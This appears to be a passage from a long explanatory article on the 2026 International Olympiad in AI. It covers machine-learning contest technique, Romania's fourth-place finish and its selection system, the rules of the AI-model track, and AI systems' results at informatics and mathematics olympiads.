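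| Photograph | True count | Constant answer | Density map | Density map with shrunken copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 45 | 14 | 13 |
| B | 30 | 45 | 27 | 28 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 47 | 46 |
| D | 93 | 45 | 84 | 89 |
| Mean absolute error | | 24 | 4 | 2 |

**Checking without the test data.** Four photographs are too few for a reliable check, and the contestant chose the remedy after looking at one of them. Cross-validation is sounder. The contestant divides the 200 photographs into five groups of 40, trains on four groups and measures the error on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been used once for checking. If the five errors are 3.6, 4.4, 3.9, 5.1 and 4.0, the average is 4.2.

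The results differ by up to 1.5 birds between groups even though the method is the same, so a new version with an average of 4.1 may be no better. A version that does better on all five groups is probably a real improvement. Cross-validation requires five rounds of training, which at ten minutes each would take 50 minutes of the six hours. A contestant short of time might check on a single group instead and accept a rougher estimate.

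The contestant can then check their own error estimate against the provisional score. If the estimate is 4.2 and the platform reports 4.6, the two roughly agree. A reported error of 11 would suggest that the hidden photographs differ from the training set, perhaps because they show different barns. In that case, more tuning on the training photographs would not help much.

### Overfitting, twice over

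Training for too long can by itself make the chicken counter less accurate. The figures below, also invented, show its average error after different numbers of passes through the training photographs.

| Passes | Error on training photographs | Error on photographs set aside |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 5.6 |

The contestant should keep the version from 20 passes, a technique the syllabus calls early stopping. The result in the middle column is better at 40 passes, but by then the network has begun to fit details of particular photographs, such as a feeding trough that happened to stand beside a large flock, and it does worse on new ones. The syllabus also lists weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the result can't depend too heavily on any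 one of them.

Overfitting to the provisional score is harder to notice, because the validation examples are new to the model. Suppose that in Antique Painting Authentication a contestant tries 20 versions of a program, that each would correctly judge 80 per cent of all paintings in the long run, and that the validation set contains 400 paintings. By chance alone, the measured accuracy of a version will typically be off by about

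√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02,

or two percentage points. The best of 20 independent results will on average be 1.87 times that amount above the truth, at 83.7 per cent. The contestant sees progress from 80 to nearly 84 per cent, but on the test set the chosen version will fall back to about 80. In practice the versions resemble one another and face the same paintings, so the illusion is usually smaller. It grows with the number of attempts, though, and six hours leave room for many.

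The data page for Pixel Efficiency lists no validation set. Unless contestants had another way to check their solutions, they needed to hold back part of the training data.

### Leaks between training and checking

A leak occurs when information about the answers gets into training in a way that won't be possible in the final test. It makes a model look better than it is. A leak can happen without cheating, and the contestant often doesn't know about it.

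A contestant could make this mistake in several ways when authenticating paintings. For example, if the data contain three photographs of each painting and the contestant splits them at random, many paintings will appear on both sides of the split. The model can then recognise a painting it has already seen without learning anything about forgery. Splitting the data by painting solves this by keeping all three photographs together. In the chicken task, pictures taken by one camera a few seconds apart would also need to stay together.

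Sometimes the training data contains a misleading clue from the start. If a museum photographed all the genuine paintings with one camera and a dealer photographed the imitations with another, a model could reach high accuracy by detecting the camera. Splitting the data by painting would not reveal the problem, because the same clue would be in both the training and validation sets. The accuracy would collapse once test photographs came from a third camera. A contestant can check for this by hiding the painting and giving the model only the border of the photograph. If the model still gets most answers right, it is using something other than the brushwork.

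### Spending six hours on one task

Contestants had six hours for three tasks, or two hours per task if they divided the time evenly. Moving on after two hours can earn more points than staying on a task that is going well. Suppose a contestant earns 60 points on Chicken Counting in the first two hours. Spending the four remaining hours on it could raise that score to 85. Spending two hours each on Radar and Concepts instead, and earning 40 points on each, would bring the total to 140.

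The first hours on a task usually produce the largest gains. The committee's criteria encourage this by favoring tasks that need several insights and give credit for partial solutions. The last few points take a lot of work and depend on small differences between models, which are the hardest to measure reliably.

Contestants also spend time waiting for their programs to run. The committee's limit for 2027 is ten minutes a run. At that length, a contestant could fit at most 36 consecutive runs into six hours, or 12 per task, and fewer after reading the statements and writing code. A sensible contestant would therefore test an idea on a tenth of the data first, so that a mistake in the program wastes one minute instead of ten.

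### Running out of memory or time

When IOAI contestants exceed a limit, the cause is more often a model or an image too large for the GPU than an algorithm that takes too many steps, the usual cause at the IOI. Even the 24 gigabytes of GPU memory available in Beijing fill up quickly.

If the photographs in the chicken task measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and the first layer of the network applies 64 filters to each, that layer produces about 67 million numbers per photograph, which occupy 268 megabytes at four bytes each. Training normally processes photographs in groups called batches. A batch of 64 would need 17 gigabytes for that one layer, and the program would almost certainly crash when it reached the later ones.

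Smaller batches solve the memory problem with few drawbacks. Shrinking the photographs also saves memory, but it may reduce the most distant chickens to a pixel or two. Cutting each photograph into tiles is safer, and it suits density maps well because a chicken on the boundary contributes part of its 1 to each tile, so the contestant can add up the tiles' counts.

Large language models reach the same limit because of their parameters. Full training with Adam stores four numbers for each parameter: its value, the rate at which the loss changes with it, and two running averages. At four bytes each, these take up 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters would fill all 24 gigabytes before processing any text. Contestants can avoid this with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, another syllabus topic, which leaves most of the model unchanged and trains only a small number of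 additional parameters.

The proposed tasks for 2027 also limit file size, to one gigabyte per solution, which is enough for 250 million parameters at four bytes each. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles that to 500 million, usually with little loss of accuracy, but a contestant who discovers the limit in the last ten minutes may not have time to make the change and check that the program still works.

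## How did Romania finish fourth?

Romania's eight students in Astana won three gold, two silver and three bronze medals. Monitorulcj.ro's *România, multiplu medaliată la olimpiada internațională de inteligență artificială din Kazahstan* (2026) lists the students with their schools and grades.

| Student | School | City | Grade | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandru Thury-Burileanu | Mircea cel Bătrân National College | Constanța | 11 | Gold |
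| Roland Petrean | Silvania National College | Zalău | 11 | Gold |
| David Georgescu | Constantin Diaconovici Loga National College | Timișoara | 11 | Gold |
| Mihnea-Teodor Stoica | International Theoretical High School of Informatics | Bucharest | 10 | Silver |
| Darius-Adrian Dobre | Matei Basarab National College of Informatics | Râmnicu Vâlcea | 12 | Silver |
| Iulian Nistor | Tiberiu Popoviciu High School of Informatics | Cluj-Napoca | 12 | Bronze |
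| Daniel-Antoniu Bence-Muk | George Barițiu National College | Cluj-Napoca | 11 | Bronze |
| Matei-Tudor Pop | Avram Iancu Theoretical High School | Cluj-Napoca | 12 | Bronze |

Five of them, including all three gold medallists, were not yet in the final grade of school, so Romania could select them again for the 2027 olympiad in Singapore.

Before Astana, Romanian students had won 27 medals at the IOAI and the separate IAIO, only two of them gold, according to Universitatea Babeș-Bolyai's *Comunicat de presă* (2026), a press release from the public university in Cluj-Napoca. The Astana team therefore won more golds than all earlier Romanian teams combined.

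### The unofficial medal table

Dumitrescu and Stanciuc both report that Romania came fourth. That rank comes from adding up individual medals by country, usually comparing golds first, then silvers, then bronzes. Russia came first with seven golds and a bronze, ahead of China and Poland, according to Новосибирские новости's *Золото в Международной олимпиаде по ИИ завоевали 2 лицеиста из Новосибирска* (2026). Polskie Radio reports that Poland won four golds and four silvers. DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* (2026) puts the hosts sixth.

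China finished ahead of Poland, and eight students cannot beat Poland's result with only four golds, so China needed at least five.

The last two columns below compare the teams in a different way, with three points for a gold, two for a silver and one for a bronze.

| Place | Country | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Points | Points from the best four medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | 7 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
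| 2 | China | 5 or more | – | – | – | 12 |
| 3 | Poland | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | Romania | 3 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | Kazakhstan | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 10 |

Romania finished seventh in Beijing in 2025, with one gold, four silvers and three bronzes. It rose to fourth in Astana with only a small improvement in its medals. If two of its three gold medallists there had won silver instead, it would have matched its 2025 medals and finished below Kazakhstan. Thury-Burileanu was the highest-placed Romanian, at 19th. The other two gold medallists placed between 20th and 37th, so either could have been close to the gold cutoff. On points, Romania rose only from 14 to 16, and 14 would have been enough for joint fourth in Astana with India, Kazakhstan and Vietnam.

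Other countries moved much further in a year. China won no golds and came 11th when it hosted in Beijing, then came second the following year.

The rank also depends on how ties are broken. Astana Hub, a technology park in the Kazakh capital, ranked Kazakhstan joint second in Beijing with Poland, India and Vietnam because each had three golds. Kazakhstan is joint fourth if silvers and bronzes are used as tie-breakers.

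Many countries are at a disadvantage because they send one team of four students instead of two teams. Even four golds would have earned such a country only fourth place in Astana, behind Poland's four golds and four silvers. In Beijing, Indonesia's four students won three silvers and a bronze, an average of 1.75 points each. Romania's eight students had the same average, but Romania came seventh and Indonesia 13th.

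Averages, in turn, disadvantage countries with eight students, because their fifth- to eighth-best students are usually weaker than their top four. Comparing only the best four medals from each country avoids most of this problem. By that measure, Romania is still behind Russia, China and Poland and ahead of Kazakhstan, though the gaps are a single point.

The table is better evidence of Romania's depth than of its exact rank. Half the contestants win a medal, so a team of eight average contestants would expect four. If each had an even chance, independent of the others, all eight would win medals about once in 256 contests. Only Romania and Russia have done so two years running. Luck can't explain 16 medals from 16 entries, though it may well explain the difference between fourth and seventh place.

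A country's rank is also a weak indicator of how well its best student did. Kazakhstan's Dauzhan Beketov came second individually, 17 places above Thury-Burileanu, but his country finished two places below Romania.

### From the local round to the national team

Romania picks its IOAI team through the National AI Olympiad (ONIA in Romanian) and further tests. The proposed syllabus for 2025–26, *Programa pentru Olimpiada Academică de Inteligență Artificială* (2025), adds topics at each stage.

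| Stage | What the proposed syllabus adds |
|---|---|
| Local | Python, preparing data, search algorithms, regression, decision trees |
| County | Combining several models, clustering, basic work with text and images |
| National | Neural networks and pretrained models, plus reinforcement learning for grades 11 and 12 |
| Selection of the squad | Nothing new, but everything from grades 9 to 12 |
| Selection of the teams | Further topics, which the syllabus does not name |

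At the local stage, students may use the internet without restriction. The national competition rules let school inspectorates, the ministry's county offices, skip that stage and start with the county round when few students want to take part.

The 2026 national stage took place at the Politehnica university in Bucharest from 17 to 20 April (HRIA, 2026). The Romanian Hub for Artificial Intelligence (HRIA), a national research project that links universities, companies and public bodies, co-organised it. HRIA's director, Adina Florea, also chairs the olympiad's scientific committee. The Ministry of Education awards the medals, and the organisers rank each grade separately, so Thury-Burileanu's silver in April doesn't show how he compared with students in other grades. The selection tests allow that comparison because everyone who takes them faces material from all four grades.

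The best students from the national stage join the squad, where they train and sit further tests for places in the teams. They still have a lot to learn. For example, the proposed Romanian syllabus does not mention transformers, which the IOAI expects contestants to know, so students must learn about them in squad training or on their own. It does include reinforcement learning, which is missing from the international syllabus.

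Emil-Andrei Burloi, a 10th-grader from Bucharest, reached the squad in 2026. He told the news site HotNews that he first taught himself with online tutorials and articles, and received more structured training only after he qualified, according to Vremea Nouă's *În loc să ne temem de AI* (2026), which reprinted part of the interview. Other students can follow some of the same lessons because the organisers put recordings of earlier squads' courses on YouTube. The organisers also keep a practice platform with past problems open all year.

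In a statement quoted by Monitorulcj.ro, the ministry says its cooperation with HRIA and the Union of Computer Science Teachers of Romania (UPIR), a professional association, made the team's selection, training and trip to Astana possible. The statement does not give the length or cost of the training, or how the three organisations split the bill.

The general rules on school competitions, in an annex to the Ministry of Education and Research's order *Ordin pentru aprobarea Normelor metodologice privind organizarea și desfășurarea olimpiadelor școlare* (2025), explain the funding more clearly. Students and teachers pay nothing to take part. A national commission, chaired by a state secretary, draws up the budget for national competitions and for sending Romanian teams abroad, then requests the money from the ministry's finance department. However, the ministry may approve a competition without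 funding it, so official status does not prove that the state paid for everything.

The same rules decide who reaches the national stage of a subject olympiad. Each of Romania's 41 counties and each of Bucharest's six sectors gets one place per grade, for a total of 47. The ministry also pays for extra places, which go to the students with the next-best scores in the country. It funds 43 of these per grade in mathematics, informatics, physics, chemistry and biology, and 23 in other subjects. Up to 90 students per grade can therefore qualify in informatics, but only up to 70 could qualify in AI if the ministry treats it as a separate subject.

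The guaranteed places help students from counties without a strong olympiad tradition, while the extra places go mostly to counties with one. A student who comes second in Cluj can still qualify with a high enough score.

### The European olympiad in Cluj-Napoca

Three weeks before Astana, Romania hosted the first Central European Olympiad at Babeș-Bolyai University from 14 to 19 July. Romanian students won one gold and seven silvers, according to ministry figures in *Romania wins one gold, seven silver medals at first Central European Olympiad* (Dumitrescu, 2026).

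The contest's two names have caused some confusion. The university and the ministry call it the Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, or CEOAI. In November, Mărăcine (2026) introduced Burloi as the winner of Romania's only gold at the European AI Olympiad in the original HotNews interview, *În loc să ne temem de AI, mai bine să găsim modalități*. UOI (2026), the website of Ukraine's informatics olympiad, confirms that both names refer to the same event. Burloi's was the only Romanian gold in Cluj-Napoca, so the interview does not contradict the three golds from Astana.

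On each of two days, contestants had five hours to solve three tasks worth 100 points each. The Ukrainian winner scored 323 out of 600, according to RKB's short report on the Czech site Root.cz, *Prvý ročník Európskej olympiády v AI (EUROAI)*. The problems included reading text from images, working out how a model reaches its answers, and the security of machine-learning systems.

UOI lists 94 contestants from 24 countries, but the university announced more than 200 students from 32 countries at the opening. The larger figure probably includes guest teams from outside Europe. The medal shares are the same as at the IOAI, which means about eight golds and 16 silvers for 94 contestants. Romania therefore won nearly half the silvers, and all eight of its medallists were in roughly the top quarter.

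This is strong evidence of depth, because Burloi was not in the Astana team. Tribuna Învățământului's *Elevii români, medaliați la Olimpiada Internațională de Inteligență Artificială de Iarnă* (2026) lists the three Romanians who won a silver and two bronzes at the IAIO in Ljubljana in February, and none of them was in the Astana team either. At least 12 different Romanian students therefore won medals at international AI olympiads in 2026, or 19 if nobody competed in both Cluj-Napoca and Astana.

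Romania had advantages in Cluj-Napoca, though, so its result there should count for somewhat less. Delegations usually have four students, but Romania had at least eight. The contest also ran on Nitro AI's website, and the Romanian syllabus recommends Nitro AI's practice platform, so the home students probably knew the system better than their rivals. The 2027 edition, in Serbia, will be a fairer test.

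### Was it "talent alone"?

According to the headline of Stanciuc's article in The Next Web, a technology news site, Romania won its medals "on talent alone". Stanciuc writes that the most telling thing about the result is "how little the state had to do with it".

Stanciuc gives several reasons. Romania spends well under 1 per cent of its GDP on research and development, against an EU average of above 2 per cent. The European Commission has found that Romanians' basic digital skills are low and that the country struggles to keep its computing graduates. Romania has an AI strategy for 2024 to 2027, but the government quietly dropped its best-known AI project, an "adviser" called ION. Political instability has also put at risk a proposed AI factory worth up to €8 billion.

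These are serious weaknesses, but they have little to do with how a country trains eight teenagers. Research spending pays mainly for laboratories and scientists. The figure for basic digital skills describes the average adult, whereas an olympiad team consists of a few exceptional students. Even if ION had worked, it would not have taught anyone to train a neural network. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Romania's AI policy contributed little to the medals, but it does not support the same claim about the country's education system.

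It is also hard to explain Romania's ranking by talent alone. Gifted children are presumably about as common in Germany or France as in Romania, so both countries have several times as many because their populations are larger. Yet Stanciuc reports that Romania finished ahead of both. Romania must be doing more to find such students or to train them, or more of them must want to compete.

Public institutions do much of that work. The ministry sets the rules, awards the medals and supports the selection, while public universities host the contests and supply organisers. Seven of the eight students in Astana attended state schools, and the eighth, Stoica, attended a private school in Bucharest.

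Many of these schools are highly selective, and olympiad results can help a pupil get in. Ministerul Educației și Cercetării's *Ordin privind aprobarea Metodologiei de înscriere în clasa a IX-a* (2026) provides a separate route into high school for pupils who have won a national olympiad in grades 5 to 8 or one of the top three prizes at a recognised international contest. According to Tribuna Învățământului's *Elevii premianți la olimpiade se înscriu la liceu fără susținerea evaluării naționale*, these pupils do not have to sit the national exam that others take. This makes it easier for the strongest young mathematicians and programmers to end up in the same few schools, with teachers who know how to prepare them.

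Those teachers have decades of experience in informatics. Romania proposed the Central European Olympiad in Informatics and hosted the first one, in Cluj-Napoca in 1994, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *Team Romania wins one gold, two silver medals*. Romanian students still do well in these contests. *Elevii români domină Olimpiada de Informatică din Europa* (Stoian, 2026) reports that Romania's four contestants won three golds and a silver at a European informatics olympiad in Slovenia in July 2026. Later that month, the junior team had the best result at the European junior contest, with two golds, a silver and a bronze, according to Jurnalul's *România, locul I în Europa la informatică pentru juniori* (2026). Students with this background still have to learn machine learning, but they already know how to program and work under contest conditions. Thury-Burileanu, one of these students,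 won his earlier medals in informatics and applied computing.

Nobody disputes that the state helped Kazakhstan's team, which finished two places from Romania's. Kazakhstan's Competitive Programming Federation ran a year of selection, training camps and specialised lessons with support from two ministries, according to DKNews.kz. Romania's arrangement looks broadly similar, with a professional association and a ministry working together, though the Kazakh account has more detail on the training.

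Stanciuc's view does fit the early stages. AI is not an ordinary school subject in Romania, and Burloi says that many students at the international AI olympiads started as he did, by teaching themselves. Thury-Burileanu also began with his own experiments. By the time such students train with the squad, they have already done much of the learning themselves, and the state has mostly tested them.

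The older olympiad system explains Romania's success better than the new competition rules do. The IOAI team won eight medals in Beijing before those rules existed, so they cannot be the reason for that success. Officials have an obvious interest in claiming more credit. Daniel David, the university's rector, signed the rules in November 2025, and at the opening in Cluj-Napoca he said that as education minister he had proposed and supported the teaching of AI in schools and universities.

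### Who is left out?

Schools don't teach the subject, so students have to discover it elsewhere, and then they need a computer, a good internet connection and plenty of free time. The free lessons and practice problems reduce the cost, but only for students who know the olympiad exists. Success can also depend on having a teacher who has prepared contestants before, and such teachers are not spread evenly across the country.

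The Astana team's members came from six cities, and only one went to school in Bucharest. Petrean goes to school in Zalău, a fairly small county seat. But all eight schools are in cities, and three are in Cluj-Napoca, a centre of the software industry.

The ministry treats rural pupils as needing their own contest in at least one subject, mathematics. Ministerul Educației și Cercetării's *Regulament Concurs Olimpiada Satelor din Romania 2026* sets out a free competition for grades 5 to 8 that is open only to village schools. The AI olympiad starts in grade 9, so a village pupil who wants to take part will usually have to get into a high school in town first. The exemption from the entrance exam helps only those who have already won a major prize.

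Girls also seem to be missing. Judging by their first names, all eight students in Astana and all four Romanians at the IAIO were boys. A lack of able girls is unlikely to be the reason, since Romania came first at the 2026 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (Mediafax, *Romania Takes First Place at the 2026 European Girls’ Mathematical Olympiad*, 2026). Three of its four medallists there came from the private school in Bucharest that Stoica and Burloi attend.

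## Could an AI system have won the medal?

No AI system could have won Thury-Burileanu's medal, because the organisers rank AI systems separately from students. But they designed the new AI Models Track, IOAI², to use the same tasks on the same two days, so its results could in principle show whether an AI system would have scored high enough for gold.

### How the AI track works

Under IOAI's rules for the track, entrants receive each day's three tasks through Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, when the students' round begins. Each system has six hours a day and up to 50 submissions per problem. The organisers supply the short prompt that starts the system and another to use if it stops by itself. People may watch it work and restart a failed service, but may not correct or improve its answers. The system must also write a short report on every problem within 30 minutes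 of the end of each day.

Entrants run their systems on their own hardware, and IOAI doesn't limit how much they use. Only the submitted code runs on a standard Kaggle machine with one GPU, ideally for less than half an hour. A system can therefore run experiments on hundreds of GPUs before submitting, whereas each student in Beijing had one. A contest day has time for 36 ten-minute runs on one GPU, or 3,600 on a hundred.

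Entrants must declare whether their system used the internet, search tools, several agents at once or private software. They are also expected to publish the run's cost in dollars and the number of tokens it used.

An organisation may enter up to three models, one of which may be unreleased. The unreleased model gets a rank but cannot win an award, since nobody outside the organisation could reproduce its result. For the others, the jury checks a timestamped record of everything the model received, wrote and ran. An organisation cannot withdraw after a poor result, but it can appear on the leaderboard under a pseudonym if it gives up its claim to a medal, so the public might not learn whose result it was. Under the rules, the award is a certificate at gold, silver or bronze level.

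By early December 2026, IOAI had published no entrants, awards or comparison with the students, although its timetable put the final report in September.

### Why an AI score is not a place among the students

Even a full set of AI scores would not directly show whether an AI system could have won the medal, because the organisers set each system's points relative to the best AI result on the task and then rank the systems by percentile against each other.

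Suppose the baseline on a task is 0.60 and the best student reaches 0.90 (both numbers are invented). Suppose also that the AI track uses the students' formula, with the best AI result as the maximum. The table compares a weak group of AI entrants with a strong one.

| AI system | Raw result | Points in the AI track | Points on the students' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of a weak group | 0.75 | 100 | 50 |
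| Second in a weak group | 0.69 | 60 | 30 |
| Best of a strong group | 0.98 | 100 | 127 |
| Second in a strong group | 0.90 | 79 | 100 |

A system with 79 points may be as good as the best student, while one with 100 may be only half as far above the baseline as that student. Percentiles have the same weakness, because a system that beats 90% of the AI entrants could be behind most of the students or ahead of all of them.

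A proper comparison would convert a system's raw results on all six tasks using the students' maximum scores, then compare the total with that of the lowest-scoring gold medalist. Under the rules, only the IOAI may compare systems with humans, "in bounded form", and the systems' underlying scores remain private.

Outsiders could try the calculation, because IOAI's call for 2027 tasks links to the 2026 problems. They would need the students' results to find the gold cutoff. They would also need a model trained before the tasks became public, since a later model's training data might include solutions.

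### A machine ahead of every student in informatics

The closest thing to a live comparison took place at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), also in August 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chipmaker Nvidia that attempted the six problems during the contest, before they were public. The system had the same time and submission limits as the students and no internet access.

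| | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's system | 535.40 |
| Best student | 498.27 |
| Gold threshold | 361.12 |

A year earlier, an OpenAI system had ranked behind five of the 330 students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*.

Nvidia's method relies on producing far more programs than a person could write. Over five rounds, the model wrote 1,800 programs per problem, of which 50 were submitted. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 candidates, and software submitted ten that differed from one another as much as possible. The contest platform returned a score for each subtask, and the model used those scores and the best earlier programs to write the next round's candidates. In the fifth round, the model wrote 1,000 candidates, along with test inputs and a scoring script that the team's software used to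 choose the last ten.

Much of the score comes from the retries. On the 2025 problems, a general version of the system averaged 304 points with one attempt per problem and 502 after five rounds. Gold that year required 438.3. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) shows a similar effect on the 2026 problems, where a different method of revision raised a system's expected score from 240 to 385.

Nvidia's score is unofficial because the olympiad did not supervise the run. The system also used up to 760 GPUs at once, so Ficek and colleagues say it did not compete with the students on equal resources. Luck played only a small part in the result. In five later runs, the standard version of the method averaged 521.72 points, although the lowest score, 495.0, would have been just below the best student's.

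Comparisons can also put the AI at a disadvantage. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares contestants' IOI scores with those of an AI that had one response per run, while the contestants had five hours for three tasks and could revise their work.

The objection about computing power became much weaker within three months. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a set of test results from a company that evaluates models, reports that in November two general-purpose models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, earned full marks on all 18 problems from three years of the olympiad. They worked without internet access and, unlike the students, received no scores while they worked to show whether a program was good enough. Vals AI says the 2026 problems came out only after the models were trained. The average cost was $5.31 a problem for Gemini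 and $6.50 for GPT-6 Astra, or about $32 and $39 for a six-problem olympiad.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model, so it is hard to say what an AI system can do at an olympiad without describing its setup. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, averaged 48.94 per cent in Vals AI's tests. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that the same model scored 600 out of 600 on the 2026 problems with a workflow that divides the job into solving, reviewing, note-keeping and checking.

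### Perfect scores in mathematics

AI systems had already earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2026, two weeks before the Astana contest. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, also known as Xiaohongshu, scored 42 out of 42. The best AI score in 2025 was 35, achieved by both Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Huawei also announced a perfect score in 2026, according to the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad.

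Other systems did less well on the same six problems, partly because they were marked more strictly. Nvidia officially entered a system, and the olympiad's graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that two AI graders had given the same work about 32. The second grader repeated the first one's mistake of giving too much credit for the proofs on Problems 3 and 6. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gave no points for a proof missing any essential step. Of the five models it tested, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems.

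Marking is less of a problem at the IOAI, where a program computes the score from a model's predictions on hidden data. It would become a problem if the organisers used the pen-and-paper tasks they have invited for 2027. The International Linguistics Olympiad offers a precedent. *The IOL-AI Challenge*, by Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, describes a 2026 competition in which members of the official jury marked AI answers by the same criteria as the students'. This puts people and AI systems on the same scale, unlike the IOAI² rankings.

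### Closer to the tasks in Astana

Solutions are harder to check at the IOAI than in informatics or mathematics, which could matter for an AI system. It can test an IOI program against a slower one known to be correct, but it can only estimate from limited data how well a chicken-counting model will do. With 50 submissions and thousands of private experiments, it could also overfit to the provisional scores, as a student could.

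Results from machine-learning contests are therefore more relevant, but they are harder to find. In March 2026, participants in a monthly Kaggle contest predicted which customers of a telephone company would leave. Entries were scored by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen customer who left a higher risk than a randomly chosen one who stayed. According to NVIDIA's developer blog, AI agents helped build the winning entry, which combined 150 models selected from 850. The models were stacked in four levels, with each level's predictions feeding the next.

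This is good evidence that AI agents can do the daily work of such a contest, which is mostly writing code for one experiment after another. But a person guided the agents throughout, which the IOAI² rules forbid. The approach would also be hard to fit into a contest day on one GPU, because training 850 models would take more than 14 hours even at a minute each. The IOAI's scientific committee prefers tasks that resist such brute force, so a system in Astana would probably have needed some insight into each problem.

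In 2025 an OpenAI model led early but finished second to a human in a ten-hour contest run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. The contest was in heuristics, where programs compete to find the best answer they can because a perfect one is out of reach. This is closer to the IOAI than a problem with an exact solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI model came first at AtCoder in 2026, with 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best person. The people it beat were some of the best competitive programmers in the world, whereas IOAI contestants are school students.

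Taken together, these results make it likely that a leading AI system of August 2026 could have scored above the gold cutoff in Astana. Gold required only a higher total than the student in 38th place, and the equivalent threshold at the IOI was 60 per cent of the available points. The main doubt is whether a system could have handled six unfamiliar machine-learning tasks without guidance, and no published result tests that directly. It is a little less certain that a system would also have beaten Thury-Burileanu, who placed in the middle of the gold medallists. A system would have had a better chance by November, when there were models that got full marks at the IOI for under $40.

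### What is a human medal worth now?

The organisers do not think that strong machines make the student contest pointless. One of the stated principles of IOAI² is that "AI models will never overshadow human capabilities, resilience and ingenuity". As a prediction about scores, this was out of date within weeks, at least in informatics. The organisers have a better case in the olympiad's aims, which a machine can't undermine by scoring higher. *Hosting Global AI Olympiad, Kazakhstan Looks Beyond Competition* (Birbayeva, 2026) describes these aims as finding talented students, building an international community of future researchers and encouraging discussion of AI's opportunities and ethical problems.

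Gold goes to the top twelfth of the students, regardless of how well AI systems perform. Thury-Burileanu's 19th place still shows that he did better than more than 400 strong students on the same tasks.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think the medal has lost value. Ten years ago, someone who could solve olympiad problems had a scarce skill that employers would pay for. If software does the same work for a few dollars, the skill is no longer scarce, and a contest that ranks people by it may be choosing them for the wrong thing. A science olympiad differs from chess, the usual counterexample, because governments and universities treat its medallists as future scientists. People still admire chess grandmasters although computers have been stronger for decades, but nobody expects their moves to be useful.

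The best reply to the sceptic is that people who use AI systems still need to know when the results are wrong. Someone who has never seen a model identify the camera instead of the painting is unlikely to look for that mistake in an AI agent's work. The Kaggle entry fits this argument, since a person decided what the agents should do. It is less clear how long the argument will hold, because Nvidia's IOI system needed no such guidance during the contest and the perfect IOI scores came from models working alone.

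Supervision matters to both sides of this debate. The organisers need it because a gold medal might otherwise show only that a student had access to a good model. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses university and school programming contests to measure what people can do without AI, which makes sense only if contestants really compete without it.

AI also makes a leak more dangerous. In Beijing, team leaders saw the tasks about three hours before the start, while the students still had their own devices. A hint might once have given a student a little time to think. The two best models in Vals AI's tests took 24 and 32 minutes on average to solve an IOI problem, so a student with a leaked task could now get a complete solution before the contest began. Quarantining the adults is much more important than it was when most olympiads wrote their rules.

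Early selection rounds are more exposed to AI use. Romania's local round allows unrestricted internet access, so a high score there may partly reflect a student's use of AI. Later rounds can remove students who can't repeat the performance under stricter conditions, but they can't reinstate a student who worked honestly and lost a place to someone who didn't.

Supervision can prove that a student did the work alone, but it does not answer the sceptic's main doubt, which is whether the work is still worth doing alone. In one respect it even strengthens the sceptic's case, because stricter conditions make the contest less like a job in which everyone uses AI. Harder tasks would not solve this either. The organisers want more theory in 2027, though they do not mention AI as a reason, and results at the mathematical olympiad have shown that machines can do pen-and-paper problems too.

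The 2025 rules allowed one small chatbot and excluded stronger models, which left most of the work to the student. If students could use an assistant as strong as the best models of late 2026, nearly all of them might produce a good solution to every task, and it would be hard to tell the 19th-best student from the 90th.

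## Is he right that relying on chatbots weakens thinking?

Thury-Burileanu expects AI to change the future radically. Sîrbu quotes him warning that if we come to rely only on tools such as ChatGPT, we risk losing the capacity to think for ourselves. This worries him more than the possibility that AI will control us. He thinks AI should help us think better, not think in our place.

The word "only" limits the warning to people who use chatbots for nearly everything. Emil-Andrei Burloi, the gold medallist from Cluj-Napoca, gave similar advice in November. He told Mărăcine that it is intelligent to use AI to understand something better or to get ideas, but not to let it think for you. According to Vremea Nouă, he believes pupils who have ChatGPT do all their homework harm their own learning.

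Burloi is talking about learning less and Thury-Burileanu about losing an ability, and these claims need different evidence. The invented scores below show the difference. All the students take two tests without AI, and some of them use AI for a term between the tests.

| | AI users before | AI users after | Other students before | Other students after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI users learn less | 40 | 55 | 40 | 65 |
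| AI users lose a skill | 70 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Students who learn less than their classmates still improve, whereas losing a skill means getting worse at something they could already do. Both young men also claim that the effect depends on how people use AI.

### What the Stanford review found

Most research on AI in education can't settle whether relying on chatbots weakens thinking. If students who use chatbots a lot get lower marks, the chatbots may have harmed them, or weaker students may use chatbots more. The best way to tell is an experiment that gives AI to randomly chosen students and compares them with the rest.

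AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues published in November, shows how rare good evidence is. Their collection held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026, but only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect, and 42 of those were about students' use of AI. Most of the new studies took place at universities, so they provide less evidence about school pupils.

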